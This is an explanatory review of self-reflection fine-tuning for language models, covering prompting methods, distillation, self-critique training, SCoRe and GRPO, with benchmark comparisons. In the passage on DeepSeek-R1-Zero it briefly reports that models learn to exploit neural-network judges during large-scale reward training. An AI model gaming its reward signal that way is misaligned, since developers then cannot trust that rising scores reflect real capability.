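# Self-reflection fine-tuning of language models: effects on output quality and internal organisation

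## What self-reflection fine-tuning is and what is claimed for it

Self-reflection fine-tuning is further training of a language model so that it examines and, where needed, revises its reasoning before it gives a final answer. Developers apply it to models that already write fluently, mostly to raise their scores in mathematics, programming and science. After such training a model writes out its working first, and somewhere in the working it goes back over what it has written. Asked for 17 × 24, it might produce this:

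> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. 340 + 68 = 408. The answer is 408.

Everything before the last sentence is the reasoning trace. The figure 398 is a candidate answer, meaning one that appears in the trace before the model gives its final answer, which here is 408. The reflection starts at "Wait" and runs to the new sum. Researchers call this reflection corrective because it turned a wrong candidate into a right one. If the model had reached 408 at once, checked the sum and kept it, the reflection would have been confirmatory. A reflection can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

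Words like "wait" or "hmm", which often open a reflection, are called hesitation tokens. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that "wait" was the most common hesitation token in DeepSeek-R1 series models. A model backtracks when it drops a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try another.

### How a language model computes and how training changes it

A language model's basic operation is to estimate which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network processes the result, and the layer adds the output of both to the list. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model used in several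 experiments on reflection, has 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers each. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

What each layer does depends on the weights, which in this case are about 1.5 billion numbers that change only in training. Activations change with every token.

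The loop explains why written working could help. Once "340 + 68" is in the text, the model processes it like any other input and has to do a short addition instead of a whole multiplication.

During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the token that came next a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions that contain a mistake and its correction. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, the procedure is called distillation.

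Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The model makes several attempts at a problem, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer equals 408 or whether a program passes its tests. When RLVR rewards only the result, the model becomes more likely to write "wait" if the traces that contain it tend to score well, whereas SFT teaches the model to write "wait" because the examples contain it, whether or not it helped there.

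Studies usually compare the trained model with its base model, which is the model before the reasoning or reflection training in question. They commonly measure accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, has 1,319 test questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. Some early results on reflection come from tests of 100 questions, where one percentage point is a single question.

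### Three forms of reflection

The multiplication above is an example of reflection within a single reasoning trace. The trace contains the error, the doubt and the correction, and the model receives no outside feedback that 398 is wrong. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, reflect this way.

In critique and revision, the model writes a draft, is told in a separate step to look for faults in it, and then writes a new version. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the process into initial response, feedback and refinement, and add that some systems skip the feedback and rewrite the draft directly. The instruction to look for faults hints that the draft may need changing, which can make the result worse when the draft was correct.

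In a retry after failure, the model is told that its attempt failed, writes a note on what probably went wrong, and tries again with the note in its context. Being told of the failure helps a good deal. A model reflecting inside its own reasoning trace has to work out for itself whether its answer is wrong, which may be harder than correcting it.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) presents a method that rewards a model when its second attempt at a task succeeds, but applies the reward only to the tokens of the note it wrote about its first attempt. The aim is to make the model better at diagnosing failures in general, without training it specifically for the task at hand. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) extends the idea to tasks the model hasn't seen. A model reads a batch of attempts by an agent (a model that takes actions in some environment) and writes new standing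 instructions for it. The reward is the agent's average score when it replays the same batch under those instructions.

Results from one form do not automatically carry over to another, and some of the early disagreement about reflection came from treating them alike.

### From prompting to training

Some researchers were already fine-tuning models to correct themselves in 2023, but two prominent systems of that year relied on prompts alone. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and comments kept in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n, comments that a formula would be faster, and rewrites the code to use n(n+1)/2. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models.

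The gains behind that average varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. GPT-3.5 gained nothing in mathematics. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded to 94% of the maths problems by saying that everything looked good. When an outside source could flag the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to five points or more.

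Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built the retry form in *Reflexion*. One language model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a lesson. The system keeps the last one to three lessons in context for the next attempt, and the weights never change. In ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household tasks, the agent completed 130 within 12 trials, an improvement of 22 points over the same agent without reflection. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Reflexion scored 91%, against 80% for GPT-4. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the written lesson improved results by 8 points over a plain record of the last failed attempt.

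On HotPotQA, though, the agent retried only after a grader with access to the correct answer had marked the agent's answer wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much such a grader matters. They prompted models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, which they called intrinsic self-correction, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer. CommonSenseQA in the table is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

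| Accuracy, % | First answer | With grader | No grader, one round | No grader, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Accuracy cannot fall with the grader, because the model reconsiders only its wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy would tend to rise even without any insight, since a model that is told its answer is wrong can rule out that option and guess again. Without the grader, every score in the table dropped. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answers, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

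Huang and colleagues found two further flaws in earlier comparisons. First, the comparisons did not account for the number of responses each method used. A method in which several copies of a model debate the answer scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Second, the initial prompts could be unclear. One Self-Refine task requires text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original first prompt did not make this requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues added it to that prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction reduced coverage to 75.1%.

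These results raise a question that Huang and colleagues asked: if a model can correct its answer, why did it not give the correct one to begin with? The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which is often true of people and may be true of models for some tasks. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that models are better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding mistakes in their own reasoning.

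Kamoi and colleagues, reviewing work up to May 2024, similarly found no study showing that prompting a model to correct itself works on general tasks without reliable outside feedback. They did find that self-correction had succeeded where researchers fine-tuned a model on large amounts of correction data. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) turned to training because prompting had failed. Before this training, their model solved 52.6% of problems from the MATH benchmark on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. The second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%. They thought training could reverse this because models often have knowledge they fail to use. For example, a strong model can often complete part of a proof when given the rest, but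 still fail to write the whole proof from scratch.

Training for reflection then spread quickly, with some embarrassing failures, such as Reflection 70B, a 2024 model whose advertised scores outside testers could not reproduce. By October 2026, almost all current models were reasoning models or offered a reasoning mode, according to Raschka (2026) in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up*. Raschka describes a reasoning model as essentially a conventional model with added RLVR. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that these systems have improved most clearly in mathematics, coding and science. Reflection inside the trace is now an ordinary feature of leading models, but its contribution is harder to isolate because the training that produces it also changes much else.

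### What people claim for it

Advocates of self-reflection fine-tuning tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the training improves answers, that the written reflection causes the improvement, and that the training changes the model's internal organisation.

Test scores are enough to show whether self-reflection fine-tuning improves answers, provided that the base model and the trained model are given the same questions and equally careful prompts, and that the comparison accounts fairly for the extra text the trained model writes. It helps if someone other than the developer runs the test.

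A higher score after training does not show whether the reflections caused the improvement. Suppose a base model solves 50 problems out of 100 and its trained version solves 70, with a reflection in every trace. If the trained model's first candidate answers were right on only 52 problems, the reflections produced nearly all of the gain. If they were right on 68, the reflections added only two points, and the training mainly made the model better at reaching a correct answer on its first attempt. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison on mathematics problems, and its results look much closer to the second case.

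Kang and colleagues count only what follows a candidate answer as reflection, so the comparison misses cases where a model drops a bad approach partway through. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites some researchers who say reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing and others who say it is often superficial. Extra text may also help simply by giving the model more steps of computation, regardless of its content. To separate these possibilities, experimenters have to cut, lengthen or replace the reflection while holding the rest of the trace fixed.

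All fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the claim that self-reflection fine-tuning changes internal organisation is empty until someone specifies what changed. There are three main possibilities, and one model could show a mixture of them.

Self-reflection fine-tuning may make sentences like "Wait, let me check" more likely without improving the internal mechanisms that find errors. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this. The experimenters disturbed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, so that its answers wandered off topic, and fine-tuned it on examples of returning to the point. The more such examples it saw, the more often it tried to correct itself, but the attempts succeeded no more often. The paper does not rule out that the continuing disturbance limited how good any correction could be.

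Alternatively, training may put existing representations to new use. A representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a step being doubtful. The base model might already compute such a pattern but make little use of it, and training might connect it to writing "wait". In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) proposed a similar account of fine-tuning in general, in which it rarely alters underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. For reflection, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in a base model that triggers backtracking when added to the activations of the trained model, but not when added to those of the base model.

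The model may instead learn new mechanisms, meaning computations that the base model does not perform. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that after SFT, attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step, take on roles in reasoning that they did not have before. Whether the model learns new mechanisms may depend on the training method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

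Researchers cannot distinguish these three cases by counting hesitation tokens, since a trained model would write "wait" more often in all of them. If only the wording changed, the trained model should repair a given wrong draft no more often than the base model does, and deleting its hesitation tokens should not hurt its performance. To test whether training reuses a pattern already in the base model, researchers would want to find that pattern, for instance with a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations), and then show that altering it alters reflection in the trained model. Finding the pattern alone is weak evidence, because a model can carry information that it never uses.

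It is hardest to show that training created a new mechanism. The case is stronger if some components are active only after training and removing them damages reflection but not other abilities. It is also stronger if researchers cannot rebuild the trained behaviour from the base model's own parts. But they may only have missed the right parts, and the case always rests partly on not having found the mechanism in the base model.

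## Training on written examples of reflection

To teach reflection by supervised fine-tuning, developers need texts in which a model checks or corrects something. Recipes differ in who writes those texts, how the developers select them, which tokens the model learns to reproduce, and what it has to write afterwards. The training procedure itself barely changes. For an example with input x and target tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, SFT adjusts the weights to lower the loss

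L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the example, given all the text before it. If the example has "Wait" at some point and the model gave that word a probability of 1%, the word adds 4.6 to the loss. At 50% it adds only 0.7.

Developers can leave tokens out of the loss, so that the model still reads them but does not learn to produce them. In the reflection example that multiplies 17 × 24, a loss over the whole trace would also teach the model to write the error "17 × 4 = 58", while a loss that starts at "Wait" would teach only the correction.

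### Reflection by the teacher only

*Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early method, used ChatGPT to improve instruction data, the pairs of requests and responses that train a model to follow instructions. ChatGPT commented on each pair using a list of criteria, such as how ambiguous the request was and how much knowledge it required, then wrote a new pair. In a second pass, it critiqued the new response's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on the finished requests and responses. The training data left out ChatGPT's comments, so the model learned to answer questions directly, without reflecting first.

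A follow-up, *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), found that rewriting the responses helped more than rewriting the requests, which makes sense because the student model learns to reproduce the responses.

The comparison model was Alpaca 7B, trained on the same 52,002 examples before they were rewritten. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 26.5% to 77.0%. The method was meant to improve the data by using a stronger teacher, so this gain is not evidence about reflection in the student. The gain may also overstate the improvement in the data. The rewriting lengthened the average training response from 66 to 377 tokens, and model judges tend to favour long answers. Alpaca was also built on the first LLaMA model, while the model trained on the rewritten data was built on Llama 2. On four multiple-choice benchmarks,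 where long answers bring no advantage, the average rose by six points.

The developer of Reflection 70B used the same name a year later for training that did put reflection into the model's own output.

### Copying a reasoning model's traces

Distillation passes reflection on directly, because the text the student model learns to reproduce includes the teacher model's expressions of doubt and its checks. In the best-known case, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a large model to write long traces with frequent reflection. It then sampled several responses to each problem from an intermediate version of that model and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained,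 and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens.

DeepSeek did not select the traces based on the reflections they contained. In one published example, the model reduces a sum of square roots to √(n⁴ + 289), writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps and finds no error. SFT teaches reflections that confirm earlier work, like this one, in the same way as it teaches corrections.

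DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on these 800,000 examples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Like the teacher, the students write a long trace before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year, the 7-billion-weight Qwen student scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-weight one 72.6%. GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but it does not write long traces, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of distillation. A better comparison for the larger student is a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps, which scored 47.0%.

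Distillation's advantage is not always so large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a result from the company Mistral in which a distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7, against 58.9 for one trained only with reinforcement learning.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B before and after fine-tuning on 920 DeepSeek-R1 traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. The training set included the roughly 15% of traces that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8% to 61.2%, and the average response grew from 1,148 tokens to 13,975. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because the fine-tuned model also learned from a much stronger teacher and used about twelve times as many tokens to work through each problem.

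They then blocked the distilled model from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Its accuracy fell to 50.3%, still far above the base model's. This test does not isolate the effect of reflection, because the list also included ordinary words like "but" and "me", and the model sometimes wrote the same expressions of doubt in Chinese.

Correct solutions in the training data don't seem to explain most of the gain either. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that training on traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on fully correct ones. Removing reasoning keywords from the traces had little effect, but shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy severely. The student models apparently learn to sustain a long, connected line of reasoning, of which reflection is only one part.

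### Training on a model's own critiques

Self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT) does without the stronger teacher. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, started from models that already reflected a lot, often to no purpose. Three were Qwen students from DeepSeek's distillation, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. The fourth, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, had also gone through reinforcement learning. The recipe has four steps:

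1. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. The same model receives the problem and its solution, with an instruction to judge whether the solution is correct and, if not, to explain why and give a better one.
3. A check against the known answer removes every critique that ends in a wrong answer. The original solution can be right or wrong.
4. The model trains on the remaining critiques. The loss covers only the critique, while the problem and the solution serve as input.

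One training example asks for the area of the larger of two triangles that share a height and whose bases are in the ratio 4 to 5. The smaller has an area of 20. The solution multiplies by 4/5 instead of dividing, and gets 16. The critique reworks the ratio, gets 25, and attributes the conflict between the two answers to the inverted fraction. But the filter checks only the final answer, so it would also pass a critique that ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch.

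After training, the model can answer a question or criticise an answer, depending on the prompt. The main results come from prompting it only to answer questions, even though SCFT used no examples of plain question answering. Wang and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version and with a self-distilled version, which they trained on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions.

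| Accuracy, % (mean of 16 attempts) | AIME 2024: original | Self-distilled | SCFT | AIME 2025: original | Self-distilled | SCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 29.0 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 22.9 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 40.2 | 37.3 | 41.3 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.6 | 57.9 | 60.2 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 45.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 53.8 |

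The 7B model benefited most, gaining 4.6 and 6.0 points over the original and 2.3 and 5.2 points over self-distillation. The 14B model gained 0.9 and 1.7 points over self-distillation, and the two small models showed no consistent advantage. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of these differences amount to less than one problem.

The way the training data was chosen also slightly inflates the result. Wang and colleagues tried seven mixtures of corrective and confirmatory critiques on the 7B model and compared them on the test benchmarks themselves. The table shows the best mixture, which had two corrective critiques for every confirmatory one and averaged 61.7% across four benchmarks. The other six averaged 60.5%, which is still a gain over self-distillation (59.1%) and the original model (58.5%), but a smaller one.

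A stronger teacher cannot explain the gain over self-distillation, because the model wrote all its own training data. When Wang and colleagues used critiques written by DeepSeek-R1 instead, the 7B model scored the same 60.2% on AIME 2024. Harder problems might explain part of the gain, since two thirds of the critiques in the best mixture start from a problem the model had got wrong, while self-distillation uses only correct solutions. The comparison also controls for the number of examples but not for the length of the answers.

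In a separate test, the 7B model criticised answers to AIME 2024 from another Qwen model, which had solved 23.3% of the problems. Before SCFT, its critiques lowered the score to 20.0% because they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. After SCFT, they raised it to 33.3%, fixing four answers and spoiling one. This is a real change in behaviour, though measured on only 30 problems. The new score is still well below the 60.2% the 7B model gets when it works alone, so starting from a bad draft still seems to hurt its performance.

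Wang and colleagues also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", the share of reflection keywords that occur in correct responses. This ratio can rise with accuracy even if the reflections are no better. They then added a reinforcement learning stage, RLERR, which raised the 7B model's scores further.

### Continuing from a mistake

SCFT trains the model to judge a complete solution. Other methods cut off a failed attempt partway and train the model to recover from it, which is closer to what a reasoning model has to do inside its own trace. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, cut the failed ones off halfway and had the model continue each one five times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and applied the loss only to those, so the model would not learn its own mistakes.

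They compared this with SFT on an equal number of the model's own correct traces. With the 7B model that Wang and colleagues used, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct traces and 37.5% after training on recoveries. The extra 2.8 points may not all come from learning to recover. Nobody checked that the first half of a failed attempt contained an error, so some "recoveries" may be ordinary solutions that began correctly. The recovery data also come only from problems that the model failed at least once, and these problems are harder on average.

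Chen and colleagues report that the untrained model scores 30.0% on AIME 2025, while Wang and colleagues report 39.4%. This difference is larger than the gain from either recipe, so scores from different papers are weak evidence of which recipe is better.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that use software tools. They return the environment to the point of the agent's first mistake, add a hint about how to recover, and let the model continue. If an automatic check confirms that the continuation completes the task, they store it without the hint so the model learns to recover unprompted. Their main scores were measured after a further stage of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much the written examples contributed.

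Kumar and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning partly because they found supervised fine-tuning on correction traces insufficient.

### Improvement over many rounds

*AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends reflection over hours of work. The agent submits a solution, receives a score and other feedback, and decides what to change before submitting again. This resembles the retry form of reflection more than a check within a single trace, because the environment supplies much of the information about what went wrong.

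To produce the examples, a teacher model turned code repositories and programming-contest problems into tasks with automatic scoring. The team kept a task only if a reference solution ran and a simple baseline scored well below that solution, which left room for improvement. A teacher agent then worked on each task over many rounds, often with hundreds of tool calls. Its context also included "skills", which were short documents with knowledge about machine learning or the task.

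Qian and colleagues selected whole trajectories, which are complete records of the agent's work. Each trajectory had to end with a high score and obey the rules of the task, but individual rounds could fail. Failed attempts stayed in the text as context, while the loss covered only steps that made progress, such as diagnosing a failure, changing strategy or submitting a better solution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on these trajectories and older data on web research.

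The resulting model, AREX-2, won a medal in 81.8% of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench Lite, compared with 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended programming problems, it scored 70.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.4. In tests of research and general reasoning, AREX-2 scored 84.0 on BrowseComp, 52.6 on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, 92.2 on GAIA and 93.8 on DeepSearchQA.

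Comparisons with other companies' models are shaky, because AREX-2 had skills in its context on MLE-bench Lite and ran in the team's own optimised software on Frontier-CS. The team's comparison with the base model is much more informative:

| MLE-bench Lite | Medal rate, % |
|---|---|
| Base model, no skills | 28.8 |
| Base model, general skills | 41.2 |
| Base model, general and task-specific skills, more rounds | 68.2 |
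| AREX-2, same skills, original number of rounds | 75.8 |
| AREX-2, same skills, more rounds | 81.8 |

Of the 53 points between the first row and the last, 39.4 came without any training. Training added the other 13.6 points, a substantial gain that extra rounds do not explain, since the skills and the number of rounds were the same with and without training.

It is unclear whether AREX-2's gain comes from reflection. Qian and colleagues define reflection as producing a better solution from the current one and its feedback, and measure it by the average gain per productive round. By that definition, an agent that knows more about machine learning counts as better at reflection. AREX-2 was trained on long records of a capable teacher doing machine learning, so it could have gained a lot of ordinary expertise. The comparison would be fairer if it included a second model trained only on the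 teacher's finished solutions, but it does not.

AREX-2 beat the team's earlier 122-billion-weight model on all four research benchmarks, even though the new trajectories contained no research tasks. On BrowseComp, its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as its budget grew, with no feedback on whether its answers were right. But the earlier models, described in *AREX* (2026), were built on Qwen3.5, and AREX-2 on the newer Qwen3.8, so some or all of the improvement could come from the base model.

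## Training reflection through rewards

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried supervised fine-tuning before turning to rewards, and its failures shaped the method they built, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). In their set-up, the model solves a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and writes a second solution. It receives the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong.

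### Why copying corrections was not enough

Kumar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write many pairs of attempts at MATH problems, and built two training sets from them. One set kept only the pairs in which the second attempt corrected the first. The other paired a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also made an extended version of each set with pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage the model from changing right answers. The last two columns of the table give the share of all problems on which the second attempt corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

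| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, % | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on matched answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
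| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because every training example began with a wrong answer. Adding right-to-right pairs prevented most of these errors but also halved the number of corrections. With the matched answers, adding these pairs stopped corrections altogether. Kumar and colleagues call this collapse, meaning that the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes.

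The other failure was a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the mistakes the trained model makes. As training on matched answers continued, the model got better at correcting first attempts written by its original version but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in code, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model after this kind of training, up from 47.3%. But when it reviewed its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second.

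### SCoRe

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model always trains on the mistakes it currently makes, but it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a correct second attempt, both attempts improved together and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can get just as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer as by learning to correct its mistakes.

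SCoRe trains in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second attempt and penalises it if its first attempts drift from the base model's. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Because the penalty keeps the first attempt roughly fixed, the model can increase its reward only by improving the second.

The second stage rewards both attempts. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns r₁, and the second earns

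r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. Leaving aside a small KL penalty that still applies, there are four cases:

| First answer to second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 0 | 1 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 11 |
| Right to right | 1 | 1 + 10 × (1 − 1) = 1 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | 0 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −10 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 + 10 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

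Without the bonus, a successful correction and a repeated right answer would both earn 1 on the second attempt. The bonus also increases the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second answer from 1 to 11, whatever the first answer was.

On MATH, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, which is the 15.6-point improvement in the paper's abstract. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points come from fixing more wrong answers. However, the trained model also had fewer wrong answers left to fix, and it corrected 14.5% of them, up from 9.5%.

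The HumanEval result is better evidence of correction. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on a different set of Python exercises. After training, its HumanEval accuracy fell slightly on first attempts, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but rose on second attempts, from 56.7% to 64.6%. On its second attempts at the 164 problems, the trained model corrected about 25 wrong answers and spoiled 5 right ones, compared with 13 and 8 before training.

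It is less certain how much each part of SCoRe contributes. On MATH, the full method scored 64.4% on the second attempt, compared with 62.6% without the bonus and 61.4% without the first stage. The difference from the bonus amounts to about nine of the 500 test problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% in one attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. A second attempt still seems to be a good use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote gained 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent and 10.5 points when half were corrections.

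SCoRe raised the first-attempt accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, from 16.8% to 23.0% on MATH. The second attempt added only one more percentage point.

### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, from a base model without any supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. The company asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags, which rules and test programs checked. There was no second prompt and no bonus for improvement. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided neural networks as judges of reasoning because models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

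The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most later methods for training reflection also use. Older algorithms train a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a problem. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same problem and compares them with each other. If their rewards are r₁, r₂, …, r_G, output i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

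where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right and all 16 use the tags. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are right, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one, and a group in which every output is right, or every output is wrong, gives the model nothing to learn from.

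Training then changes the weights to increase the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of output i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good output has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further brings no further gain. D is a KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and β sets its size.

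GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. So if a correct trace contains three reflections, one that caught an error and two that did nothing, GRPO makes all three more likely.

DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the typical response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. Reflection became more common throughout training, and the use of "wait" rose suddenly at one point. In one trace from the middle of training, the model interrupts its work on an algebra problem to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

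The model received no reward for reflecting, so traces with reflection must have scored at least as well as the rest. Reflection may not have raised their scores, because GRPO would also reinforce reflection in traces that scored well only because they contained more ordinary working. Reinforcement learning may not have created the behaviour either, since *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which the model reflected before any reinforcement learning.

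DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the effect of rewards on reflection more clearly than DeepSeek-R1 does. DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, which may well have taught some reflection directly. It then added a reward for staying in one language, fine-tuned the model again on selected outputs, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, barely more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so most of the extra work went into readability and general usefulness.

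### Rewarding the note before a retry

*Reflect, Retry, Reward*, a paper from the company Writer, uses GRPO to train a model only on the note it writes to explain its failure before a retry. If the retry succeeds, every token outside the note gets an advantage of zero, including the tokens of the successful answer.

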